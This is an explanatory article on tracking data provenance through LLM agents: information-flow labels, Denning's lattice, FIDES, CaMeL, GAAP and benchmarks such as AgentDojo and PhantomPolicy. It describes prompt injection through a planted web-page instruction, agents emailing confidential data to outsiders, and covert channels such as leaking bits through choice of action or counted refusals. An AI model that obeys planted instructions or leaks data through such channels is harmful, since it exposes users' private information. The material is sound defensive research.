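# Tracking where an AI agent's data came from after it is summarised and merged, and using that record to limit tool calls

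## Why the origin of data is lost when an agent rewrites it

Provenance tracking for AI agents is a security technique that records which sources each piece of an agent's data came from and how the agent derived it. An agent here is a language model run in a loop, where it can request calls to outside functions and read the results. Such agents read private files and public web pages in one session, rewrite what they have read, and pass the result to functions that send email, share files or pay bills. An outgoing summary may share no phrase with the private document it came from, in which case a filter that searches for known phrases finds nothing. Provenance tracking descends from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that since the 1970s has tried to control where data may go after a program has legitimately read it.

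### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop an agent runs. An application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The model cannot run the function itself, so the application decides whether to run it and adds the result to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The whole sequence of messages, calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

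Take an agent that works for Ana, an office manager. Ana asks it to send a short briefing on the Leeds office to Eve, an outside contractor. The agent requests three tool calls:

1. It reads a private staff note, which only Ana and her colleague Ben may read: "Dan Holt's job in Leeds ends in March."
2. It fetches a public web page: "The Leeds office handles customer support for the north of England."
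3. It proposes to email Eve a two-sentence summary: "The Leeds office handles customer support for the north of England. Its team will be one smaller from the spring."

The note and the web page are sources, where labelled data enters the agent. The email is a sink, a tool call through which data leaves or has an effect. A label records who may read a piece of data and whether its source is trusted. Taint tracking automatically passes labels from inputs to everything derived from them. The note's label lists Ana and Ben as readers, which concerns confidentiality. The web page's label allows any reader but marks the text as untrusted, because a stranger may have written it. The untrusted mark concerns integrity, meaning who may have influenced the data.

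Integrity matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model then obeys as an instruction. Someone who could edit the Leeds page might add an instruction for any AI assistant to paste the latest staff note into its next email. Ana's case involves no attacker. She made an honest request, and the agent caused the leak by using a relevant file it found to help her.

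The loop also explains why the origin is lost. A file system stores the list of permitted readers separately from the note's text, and the tool returns only the text to the conversation. The application then turns the conversation into a single string for the model, which produces new text with nothing to mark which input a sentence came from. To make the sources traceable later, the application has to keep the record itself. The chain of steps in such a record, from a piece of data back to its sources, is the data's lineage.

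### One fact in three forms

Suppose the agent had proposed sending Eve a verbatim copy of the note, a summary of the note alone, or the merged summary above. Four kinds of check would perform very differently on these texts.

| Check | Copy: "Dan Holt's job in Leeds ends in March." | Summary: "One post in Leeds goes in the spring." | Merged summary with the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Detect nothing | Detect nothing | Detect nothing |
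| String matching against the note | Finds the sentence | Finds at most "in Leeds" | Finds only "Leeds", which is also on the public page |
| Classifier that reads only the outgoing text | Probably flags a named person losing a job | Could go either way | Probably passes an ordinary office profile |
| Record of lineage | Note used; Eve is not a reader | Note used; Eve is not a reader | Note and page used; Eve is not a reader of the note |

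File permissions fail at every stage because they are checked only when the note is opened. They would stop Eve from opening it, but Ana's agent opens it with Ana's rights and then writes an email. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) made the general point that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where its information goes next.

A better classifier would not solve the problem with the merged summary. If the company had announced the job cut publicly, the agent could have drawn the same two sentences from the announcement. That email would be permitted and the original would be a leak, but a classifier that receives only the text has to give both the same verdict because they are identical. String matching has a milder version of this problem, since a rule broad enough to catch "Leeds" would also block the public page. A lineage record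 therefore adds little to a simple text search when the agent copies data verbatim, but it is the only one of the four checks that has relevant information about the merged summary.

Suppose an agent reads a sensitive note and then writes an email. A record of what the model read shows that the agent read the note, but not whether anything sensitive remains in the email. The record would look the same if the agent had found the note irrelevant and written only about customer support. In that case, a strict rule would block a harmless message.

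*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) is the closest published test of Ana's situation. In one case, a user asks an agent to read a document cleared for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then to write a combined summary to email to an outside partner. The agent is allowed to read both documents, but sending the email breaks a rule. The paper's benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 cases that break a company rule and 60 safe ones, with all policy markings removed from what the model sees. Five models, all told to work fast and avoid unnecessary questions, broke the rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt lowered the overall violation rate from 95% to 41%, though the model still wasn't told which file was restricted.

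Wu and Gong then ran two checkers over the same trajectories. The first matched patterns in visible content, such as sums of money and the word "salary". It was right 96% of the time when it blocked something, but it caught only 40% of the violations. The second, Sentinel, lists every document the agent has read in the session and checks each one against the recipient before the agent sends an email. It caught 267 of 304 violating runs, about 88%, with five false blocks.

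That gap overstates the benefit of tracking lineage alone. Wu and Gong deliberately hid the markings, gave Sentinel a complete table of who may see what, and say that their pattern matcher does not stand in for a commercial data-loss-prevention product. Some of the violations in their study have nothing to do with origin, such as writing to a contact who has left the company. Lineage tracking also misses one category of violation, because a lineage record can only begin where somebody has attached a label. In that category, the user types a confidential figure straight into the chat and the agent reads no file. The list of sources stays empty, so Sentinel has to fall back on matching dollar amounts and percentages.

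### Label loss, stated formally

The same two authors, Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, define the loss exactly, under the name "semantic laundering", in a paper on agents that pass messages between departments. Let T(t) be the set of restrictions attached to a text t, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model: a summary, a paraphrase or a translation. Label loss occurs when

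T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t),

where the inclusion is strict, so at least one restriction has gone, although the meaning is kept. The clause about meaning stands in their prose and has no counterpart in the formula. It still does a lot of work. A rewriting that really removed the secret would satisfy the formula too, and dropping the restriction would then be correct.

Their example concerns "Titan", the codename of a research project under a non-disclosure agreement. An engineering log passes through two rewritings, which gives three texts:

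1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

A tracker that recognises restricted text by its keywords attaches the non-disclosure restriction to the first version. By the third version, it may attach no restriction, and a marketing agent can then put the text into a customer newsletter.

Wu and Gong's remedy is to attach restrictions to the sources of a text. A summary has the same sources as the text it summarises, whatever words it uses, and a merged text takes on the restrictions of everything merged into it. Write τ(d) for the restrictions that truly apply to data d, and π(τ(d)) for those that the tracker passes on after a rewriting. Their theorem is

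π(τ(d)) ⊇ τ(φ(d)).

If the tracker has recorded every source, the tracked set may contain extra sources but never omits one that the rewritten data depends on. In the proof, the tracker keeps a source's restriction even after a rewrite has removed all dependence on that source. This can cause false blocks but no missed violations.

The Titan chain is an awkward example because blocking its last text may be one of those false blocks. A customer who reads "Improved login security" learns nothing about Titan, not even that it exists. The merged summary about Leeds is also vaguer than the original note, but Eve can still learn from it that somebody is leaving. A tracker that looks only at sources treats both cases the same way. Distinguishing them requires a separate judgement about the content and a decision on whether to lift the label.

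*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, makes the same distinction between influence and support in general terms. A recorded dependence shows that one thing may have influenced another, but not that the first supports the second. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

The available figures on how often literal text is enough to trace data come from benchmarks, whose makers choose the mix of cases. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 scenarios in which data from a source reaches or influences a sink. Literal traces are enough in 60 of them, with a planted marker in 15 and overlapping strings in 45. Another 100 require a comparison of meaning. In the remaining 40, the source changes what the agent does, but none of its content appears in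 the action. The paper also tests a baseline that treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow. This baseline raised false alarms in 106 of 200 further scenarios that had no flow. An agent that reads web pages and writes reports always has such a path, even when no sensitive data passes along it.

Wu and Gong's results support the claim about rewriting less strongly than one might expect. Their benchmark has 20 direct leaks and 20 "multi-hop" leaks, in which information first passes through two or three agents. Keyword rules caught 13 in each group, although one would predict a drop in the multi-hop group. These rules look for types of sensitive data, which may stay visible across hops even when the wording changes. A language model judging each action in isolation caught 19 direct leaks and 16 multi-hop ones, while the source-based tracker caught all 20 in both groups.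 Tracking therefore performed best, but the groups are small and Wu and Gong tested it on their own benchmark.

### From Denning's lattice to language models

Denning's 1976 model contains storage objects, the processes that move information between them, and a set of security classes. It adds a rule ⊕ for combining classes and a relation → that states which class may flow into which. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the model requires

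class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A combination of medical and financial information may flow only into an object cleared for both. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least class above both, and ⊕ returns that class. Because of this ordering, a sequence of rewrites is secure if every step is secure.

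Denning also distinguished explicit flows, which copy or compute a value, from implicit flows, which pass through a decision. Suppose b starts non-zero and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran.

In 1977 Dorothy and Peter Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* moved the checking into the compiler, which could prove before a program ran that its supposedly nonconfidential results did not depend on confidential input. TaintDroid, presented by Enck, Gilbert and colleagues in 2010, tracked private data through smartphone apps as they ran. It belongs to a family of systems that, as Costa and colleagues explain, control only explicit flows. Blocking implicit flows as well would forbid too much, and in an agent it would ban nearly every publicly visible tool call after the first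 confidential read.

All of these systems can inspect the operations they track. For example, an instruction to add two numbers identifies both of them, so a tracker knows which labels to combine. Cai and colleagues describe trackers such as TaintDroid as following memory locations, registers and values through deterministic program states. A language model, however, takes in the whole conversation and produces new text, with no list of instructions to show which sentence drew on which document. Its choice of the next tool is just as opaque, because it happens somewhere in the model's weights rather than at a branch in the code.

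Denning's rule still applies to a summary, because she defined ⊕ without reference to the function that combines the values. But the labels become less precise, because a model call takes every message so far as input, rather than the two values an addition takes. Costa and colleagues accept this and label each response with the combined labels of everything the model was given. Once Ana's agent had the staff note in its conversation, it would therefore mark everything it wrote afterwards as readable by Ana and Ben only, including a reply to Eve about parking.

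### The AgentDojo benchmark

To measure how such rules affect an agent's ordinary work as well as its security, researchers need both tasks that it can fail and attacks that it can fall for. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides both in four simulated environments: a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, a bank, a travel-booking service, and a Slack team chat. The version that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, their tracking agent, has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places the attacker's text where untrusted data would naturally appear, in an email body or a file. After each run, fixed functions check the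 environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred, so no language model has to judge the result.

Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment and reported how often the agent finished the user's task and how often the attacker's goal succeeded. The fixed functions used for scoring counted 160 successful injections against an unprotected agent, but manual inspection reduced the count to 152.

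AgentDojo also comes without labels, so anyone who tests label tracking on it has to add them. For integrity labels, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it. This gives a clean baseline, but it requires knowing in advance which fields will be attacked, and a company deploying an agent doesn't know that.

The attacks in AgentDojo aim to hijack an agent, so the benchmark is not a good test of honest requests like Ana's. PhantomPolicy covers those better. AgentDojo's tasks are also simpler than those in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark; *StepGuard* (2026) uses both. AgentDyn has longer workflows in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The agent must revise its plan as it works, and some of the instructions it finds in third-party text are helpful. A rule against trusting any outside text would make the agent fail tasks that depend on those instructions.

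## Labels that follow data through a model call

A language model's output doesn't show which inputs influenced it, so a label tracker assumes that all of them did. It therefore needs a rule for combining labels and a loop that applies the rule whenever text enters or leaves the model. Costa and colleagues take the rule from Denning's lattice and build such a loop.

### How two labels combine

Costa and colleagues order labels from least to most restrictive. They write ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ when data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. The join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The simplest confidentiality order has two levels, public ⊑ secret, and the simplest integrity order is trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted is the more restrictive label because a system can safely treat trusted data as untrusted, but not the reverse.

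An office needs finer labels than "secret", such as a list of the people who may read a document. The join of two such lists is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

D may not read the first document and A may not read the second, so neither may read a text made from both. A label that lists more readers is less restrictive and so sits lower in the order, with "everyone" at the bottom.

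An integrity label can also be a set, listing everyone who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union. If the same two groups could write to the two documents, any of A, B, C and D may have contributed to the combined text. A longer list of writers is therefore more restrictive.

Costa and colleagues pair an integrity label with a confidentiality label and join each half separately. Ana's company trusts its own staff notes, so the labels in her case are:

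- staff note: (trusted, {Ana, Ben})
- web page: (untrusted, everyone)
- merged summary: (trusted ⊔ untrusted, {Ana, Ben} ∩ everyone) = (untrusted, {Ana, Ben})

The merged summary inherits its permitted readers, {Ana, Ben}, from the note and its doubtful authorship from the page. Eve isn't a permitted reader, so the tracker blocks the email to her.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding labels to the company's own agent tools, gives a similar example with two private emails. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't go to Marco automatically. It can't go to Priya automatically either, even if it only thanks her for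 her own figures, because it might contain something from Marco's email.

Denning gave reasons for using the least upper bound to label combined data. If the label of a combination could be weaker than the label of one of its parts, a program forbidden to run c := a could run c := a + b with b set to zero and get the same result legally. Similarly, an agent could remove the restrictions on a secret note by merging it with a blank page. Denning's rule also lets a combination flow anywhere that all of its parts may flow, which is awkward when the combination is more sensitive than the parts, as when a list of names is merged with a list of salaries. Her operator is associative and commutative, so the order in which an agent merges its sources does not affect the label of the merged text.

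### The tracking loop

Costa and colleagues split the agent into a planner, which keeps the conversation and picks the next action, and a surrounding loop that talks to the model and runs the tools. Along with the conversation, their basic planner stores one label for the whole of it, the context label. A cycle goes like this:

1. A message arrives with its label. The planner appends the message to the conversation and joins its label to the context label. Ana's request and the developer's instructions normally start at the bottom, as trusted and public.
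2. The loop sends the model the conversation and the tool descriptions. It gives the response the join of their two labels. The tool descriptions are trusted and public, so the response simply takes the context label.
3. If the response is a tool call, the planner puts that label on the choice of tool and on every argument.
4. The loop checks the labelled call against a security policy. If the call fails, the tool doesn't run.
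5. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool. The result takes the join of three things: the label on the choice of tool, the labels on the arguments, and the labels of all data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written to gets the same label. The result then goes back to step 1 as a new message.

In the formal version, a failed check ends the run. In the experiments, Costa and colleagues returned a refusal notice in place of the tool's result, so the planner could try something else.

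Ana's run looks like this:

| Event | Label on the event | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| Call to open the staff note | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| Text of the note | trusted, {Ana, Ben} | trusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| Call to fetch the web page | trusted, {Ana, Ben} | trusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| Text of the page | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |
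| Proposed email to Eve | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | call refused |

The page is public, but in this run its text is labelled as readable only by Ana and Ben. The agent requested the page after reading the note, and the result takes the label of the call. This makes some sense because the choice of page could reflect what the note contained.

A strict company would have stopped the run two lines earlier. Fetching a page sends a request to the site's server, and Costa and colleagues give website analytics as an example of an effect outsiders can see. Microsoft suggests that a read-only tool that reaches the outside world should run only when all its arguments are public. In the table, Ana's company has exempted its own website from this rule. Without the exemption, the agent would have to fetch the page before opening the note.

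Tools can also label each field of a result separately, so an email can have a trusted date and an untrusted body. The basic planner doesn't benefit from this because it appends the whole result to the conversation, and one untrusted field makes the whole context untrusted.

### Two policies for a proposed call

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for step 4. The action policy covers consequential calls, such as a bank transfer, and lets one run only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. If ℓ_f is the label on the choice of tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments, the policy requires

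ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, any readers).

The reader policy covers calls that send information somewhere. Such a call may run only if everyone who can read the channel, such as the recipients of an email, is permitted to read every argument the call sends.

Each policy leaves a gap when used alone. Under the reader policy, a planted instruction can still make the agent send a message that Ana never asked for, though only to people entitled to read its contents. Under the action policy, a planted instruction can't trigger a consequential call, but the agent may send a secret to anyone as long as its whole context is trusted. Costa and colleagues connect this arrangement to an older idea, robust declassification, and argue that a disclosure from a trusted context can be assumed intentional.

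Ana's case is a counterexample. If her agent reads only the staff note and summarises it for Eve, its context is fully trusted, but the disclosure is still a mistake. Costa and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that models misread what users want even when all the data is trusted.

The distinction matters in practice because Microsoft's post includes a sample rule, for messages to a Teams channel, that needs only one of the two conditions. It allows the message if the context is trusted. Failing that, it allows the message if every member of the channel may read the content, and otherwise it asks the user. Applied to an email to Eve, the options compare as follows:

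| What the agent has read | Action policy | Reader policy | Microsoft's sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's request | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The note | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| The web page | Refuse | Refuse only if the agent has also read the note | Allow |
| The note and the web page | Refuse | Refuse | Ask Ana |

The sample rule is a reasonable defence against prompt injection and allows far more work than the two policies together. But it would send Eve a summary of the note without asking first, unless the agent had also looked at a public web page.

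A text with a trusted label can still be wrong. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, that a system can damage integrity without outside interference by computing something incorrectly. For example, an agent that misreads a trusted invoice and pays ten times the amount still satisfies the action policy.

### Why rewording makes no difference

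The loop computes a response's label from the labels of the messages that went into the model, without using the text at any step. A verbatim copy, a summary, a French translation and a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell out the secret would all get the same label. This follows from Denning's combining rule, which does not depend on how the values are combined.

The rule doesn't depend on how the model rewords the data, so a cleverer paraphrase doesn't help an attacker. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses this property in a system that protects personal records. Its checker receives every record that conservative taint tracking has linked to an outgoing message, whereas an ordinary content filter would receive only the message. According to the paper, this lets the checker detect paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references. The tracking runs in ordinary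 code when the agent calls a tool, so it still runs if an attacker has persuaded the model to ignore its instructions.

### What the checks guarantee

Costa and colleagues claim explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues defined in *Explicit Secrecy* to state what taint trackers actually achieve. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) defines it informally. A run of a program satisfies explicit secrecy if the commands it executed, without the branching decisions, form a straight-line program that doesn't leak. For an agent, this means that replaying the same sequence of tool calls with different secrets should not change what an outsider can see.

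In symbols, let d be the contents of everything the tools can read or write, such as files, mailboxes and channels. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two such states agree on everything public. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run that started from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that for every d₁ and d₂,

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

The function g comes from the run on d₁, and the definition applies it to both states.

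Read literally, this formula covers less than the informal version, because Costa and colleagues define g with each call's arguments fixed as the text the model wrote in the original run. Suppose the agent reads the note and emails Eve a summary. Replaying that call with a different note sends Eve the same stored summary, so the outcomes match and the formula registers no leak. It covers only information that moves inside the tools, such as when a call copies a private file into a public folder. Schoepe and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating every part of a system that directly contains secrets as data. For an agent, that would include the conversation, so in the replay the model would write its arguments again from the changed note.

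The loop meets this stronger reading because the reader policy lets an argument go to a public channel only if everything in the model's context was public when the model wrote the argument. Changing the secrets leaves that context the same, so the model writes the same argument again.

That reasoning needs a deterministic model, which Costa and colleagues assume. Real models usually pick their words partly at random. Schoepe and colleagues explain how to extend their definition to random choices by tracking sets of possible outcomes, but how often each outcome occurs can also leak information. Sabelfeld and Myers warn of probabilistic channels, in which someone who can trigger many runs learns a secret from these frequencies.

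The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If someone saves a restricted note in a folder that the system labels as public, every later step will carry the wrong label forward. The loop also needs a complete list of the sources each tool may read, because a source missing from the list adds no restriction to the result.

Even with perfect labels, explicit secrecy permits some leaks through the agent's choice of action. Suppose Ana's company has two tools that take no arguments. One posts a standard notice, "The office is closed on Friday", in the public Leeds channel, and the other posts the same notice in the public York channel. Ana tells the agent to open the staff note and post in York if anyone is leaving Leeds, and in Leeds otherwise. The agent posts in York, and the reader policy allows the call because the notice is public and no argument carries the note's label. Anyone who knows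 the instruction and sees the post can infer that somebody is leaving Leeds.

This leaks one bit, because there were two possible actions. Eight such choices would leak eight bits, enough to identify one employee among 256. If the agent had written the notice itself, or had named the channel in an argument, that argument would have carried the label {Ana, Ben} and the policy would have refused the post. Refusals can leak information too. Denning described a program that conveys a secret number x by causing x security violations, which its owner counts in the log of aborted operations.

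Schoepe and colleagues consider such gaps most serious when an attacker controls the code, since the attacker can then send all the data through them. The action policy reduces this risk because a planted instruction makes the context untrusted, which stops the agent from making consequential calls. The remaining leakage is mostly accidental and comes from non-malicious requests, at about one bit per choice.

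A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out the York example. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the usual test, in which an observer must be unable to tell apart two executions that differ only in their confidential input. Each execution now makes its own choices. If d₁ =_L d₂, and the agent's runs from these states end in d₁′ and d₂′, then d₁′ =_L d₂′ must hold. The agent fails this test because a note about a departure leads to a post in York and any other note leads to a post in Leeds.

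Ordinary programs can satisfy non-interference because a compiler can determine where a secret stops influencing the program. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that the statement after an "if" runs whichever branch the program took, so reaching it reveals nothing and the compiler can drop the restriction there. An agent has no such point, because the model chooses every later step with the secret still in its conversation, and a different secret might have changed any of those steps. Enforcing non-interference would therefore block a lot of useful work. For example, after opening the staff note, Ana's agent couldn't even use a tool that posts the day's lunch menu.

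Settling for explicit secrecy recovers only a little of this work in the basic loop, because the model writes nearly all the arguments itself and each argument it writes gets the context label. It recovers more in designs that pass stored text to a tool by name, such as Costa and colleagues' FIDES.

But a program can satisfy non-interference and still fail explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy isn't simply a weaker form of non-interference. Schoepe and colleagues give a short program that outputs the secret h if h is zero, and outputs zero otherwise. An observer always sees zero and learns nothing, so the program satisfies non-interference. It fails explicit secrecy because one branch outputs h. An agent does much the same when it reads a private file and then sends the same message it would have sent without reading it.

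### Label creep

In the basic loop, the context label can rise during a run but never fall. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and judge that it makes run-time labelling too restrictive for general use, because results end up with labels too sensitive for their intended purpose. Denning's 1976 paper describes an earlier case, ADEPT, a 1960s time-sharing system in which a process took on the combined class of every file it had opened. The context label works in almost the same way.

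A single unneeded read can be enough to block a task. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find out whether Eve needs a parking space on Tuesday:

1. The context starts as (trusted, everyone).
2. The agent searches Ana's files for background on Eve and opens the staff note about Leeds. The context becomes (trusted, {Ana, Ben}).
3. The note has nothing to do with Eve or parking. The agent moves on, but the text stays in the conversation and the label stays with it.
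4. The agent writes "Do you need a parking space on Tuesday?" The loop labels the sentence (trusted, {Ana, Ben}).
5. The agent proposes to email the sentence to Eve. She isn't a permitted reader, and the reader policy refuses the call.

Without step 2, the agent would have sent the same words. Redrafting doesn't help, because the model writes every new draft from the same context. Ana could start a new session, or the agent could have sent the email before it looked through her files.

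Costa and colleagues saw the integrity version of this in their tests. In one Slack task, the agent asked for a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel to use. The unneeded list made the context untrusted, and the agent failed the task.

Long runs make the problem worse, since each private document the agent reads can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. An agent that reads with Ana's rights opens only documents that Ana may read, so she always stays on the list. After enough documents, she may be the only reader left, and the agent can then report only to her. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and tracking the labels no longer serves a purpose.

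Some of these restrictions are justified. *Sightline* (2026) counts a label as creep only if it comes from an input that did not flow into the output, which requires some way to estimate which inputs did. Such an estimate could lift the restrictions on the parking message, at the risk of occasionally lifting them on something that did depend on the note.

The basic design is already in use, at least experimentally. Microsoft's post describes an optional feature of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, that updates a context label after every tool result and attaches it to each tool call. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) still considers precise tracking through a model's output a hard problem, and instead suggests lifting labels deliberately and dividing the work so that fewer parts of a system see the sensitive data. If a separate agent with its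 own conversation had searched Ana's files and returned nothing, the agent writing to Eve would have kept its original label.

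## Keeping restricted data out of the planner's context

The context label rises because the loop appends every tool result to the planner's conversation. A planner can avoid this by storing the result in separate memory and referring to it by a variable name. In Ana's parking task, the conversation would then contain a name such as #read_file_0 instead of the staff note's text. The planner could still write to Eve about Tuesday, because nothing restricted would have entered its context.

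### Variables and the two-model pattern

Simon Willison, a software developer, described the dual LLM pattern in 2023 as a defence against prompt injection. The planner can call tools but never receives untrusted text, only the names of variables that hold it. An isolated model reads the text but has no tools, so an instruction planted in an email can make it write something false but can't make it move money or contact anyone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original version also lets the planner read restricted answers from the isolated model, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

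FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built on this idea, adds labels and hides only what would restrict the planner. Its hide step runs whenever a tool returns a result:

1. The tool returns structured data, such as a list of emails, with a label on each field.
2. FIDES compares each field's label with the context label. If ℓ_field ⊑ ℓ_context, the field goes into the conversation as ordinary text, because adding it can't raise the context label.
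3. Otherwise FIDES creates a new variable, stores the text and its label in memory, and puts the variable's name in the conversation.

The planner may therefore receive an email's date in plain text and its body as #read_emails_0.body. The context label stays where it was.

When the planner proposes a tool call, the expand step replaces each variable name in the arguments with the stored text and its label, and FIDES then checks the policy. Unlike in the basic planner, the parts of a call can have different labels. The choice of tool has the context's label, and each stored argument has its own. A policy for sending messages can therefore require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, but still allow the body to quote a web page.

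When the planner needs information from a variable, it can inspect the variable, which copies the text into the conversation and joins the variable's label to the context label. It can instead send the variable to an isolated model with a question. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of the context label and the labels of every variable in the query.

### Three emails summarised unread

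Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for a summary of the top three emails in her mailbox, sent to a colleague as a Slack message. The basic planner reads the emails and writes the summary itself. By then its context is untrusted, so a policy that permits messages only from a trusted context refuses the call. FIDES completes the task with three calls:

1. read_emails(number=3), whose result FIDES stores as #read_emails_0.
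2. query_llm("Summarise these emails", #read_emails_0), whose result FIDES stores as #query_llm_0.
3. send_message(to=colleague, message=#query_llm_0).

The isolated model writes the summary in the second call. The planner writes all three calls from the user's request and two variable names, so no email can change which tools it picks or who receives the summary. The summary inherits the emails' untrusted label, and the decision to send it remains trusted.

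An email can still corrupt the summary, for example by instructing the isolated model to return an empty one, as Costa and colleagues note. A stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted, but that would block every uncorrupted summary of outside email too.

For Ana's briefing, FIDES would store the staff note and the web page, and an isolated model would merge them. The variable holding the merged summary would get the label (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}), as in the basic loop, and the reader policy would block sending it to Eve. Hiding the note from the planner keeps the restriction off the agent's other work, but any text the isolated model makes from the note stays restricted.

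Under a more permissive policy, hiding data from the planner can let through a leak that the basic planner would have stopped. In their tests, Costa and colleagues checked emails with a rule like Microsoft's sample rule, which allows an email if its recipients are permitted or the context is trusted. The trusted-context condition ignored the labels on the arguments. Eve is not a permitted recipient, and in the basic loop the Leeds web page makes the context untrusted, so the email to her is blocked. In FIDES, the page is stored in a variable, so the context stays trusted and the email goes out with the note's contents in it.

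### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

The three-email task works because the planner can fix its steps in advance. Costa and colleagues define this property exactly. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's files and mailboxes start in state d, leaving out queries to models. A task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over all the possible starting states. At least one sequence of actions then completes the task whatever the emails say.

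Suppose the user instead asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The right tool calls now depend on what the emails say, so the planner can't use a fixed sequence. If the planner reads the emails itself, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the calendar tool. FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no, show the planner only that answer, and pass the meeting's details to the calendar tool from a variable. This works only if the policy allows a tool call that depends on one bit of untrusted data.

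Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. In about a quarter, the planner only has to pass stored results from one tool to another. About half also need an isolated model to extract or summarise something, but the steps stay fixed. In the remaining fifth, the next step depends on the data. These tasks make up 5% of the workspace environment but over 40% of banking and Slack. A typical banking example is a request to read a file and carry out the payment instructions in it.

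A planner can learn from data hidden in variables by counting the variables. Costa and colleagues also tested a planner simpler than FIDES that could pass variables to tools but could not read their contents. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Variables hid the channel names and the messages, but the planner could still count the variables, and it added Alice to the right channel. Because its choice depended on the number of messages, anyone able to post messages could have changed it.

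### Programs written before the data arrive

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which goes further in fixing the steps in advance. Its planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a modified version of Python before any tool has returned a result. A custom interpreter then runs the program and tracks how data flows between variables. If the program needs a summary, it calls an isolated model, and the summary carries the restrictions on everything passed to that model.

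Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when planning stops. CaMeL's plan can't change after a tool returns a result, whereas FIDES can inspect a variable and continue planning under the resulting restrictions. A CaMeL program can contain branches, but its planner has to write each one beforehand.

Keeping restricted data out of the planner's context gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Programs for desktop tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks. About 40% of the branch conditions in the desktop programs tested something the agent would observe during the task, since the planner couldn't know in advance which window or dialogue box would appear.

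GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) also has the planner write a program, but the planner can read some of the results and then write another. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a very small language for these programs. Each instruction either calls a tool, or compares two values and jumps to another instruction. The expression REF:2 stands for the output of instruction 2, so the interpreter can identify exactly which earlier outputs a call uses.

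GAAP's labels are the names of private items, such as "date of birth" or the path of a file. A permission is a yes or no for one item and one outside party. With Ana's briefing, the program would run as follows:

1. It reads the staff note, and GAAP labels the text with the note's file path.
2. It fetches the web page, and GAAP labels the text with that call.
3. It passes both texts to an isolated model, which writes the merged summary. GAAP gives the summary both labels.
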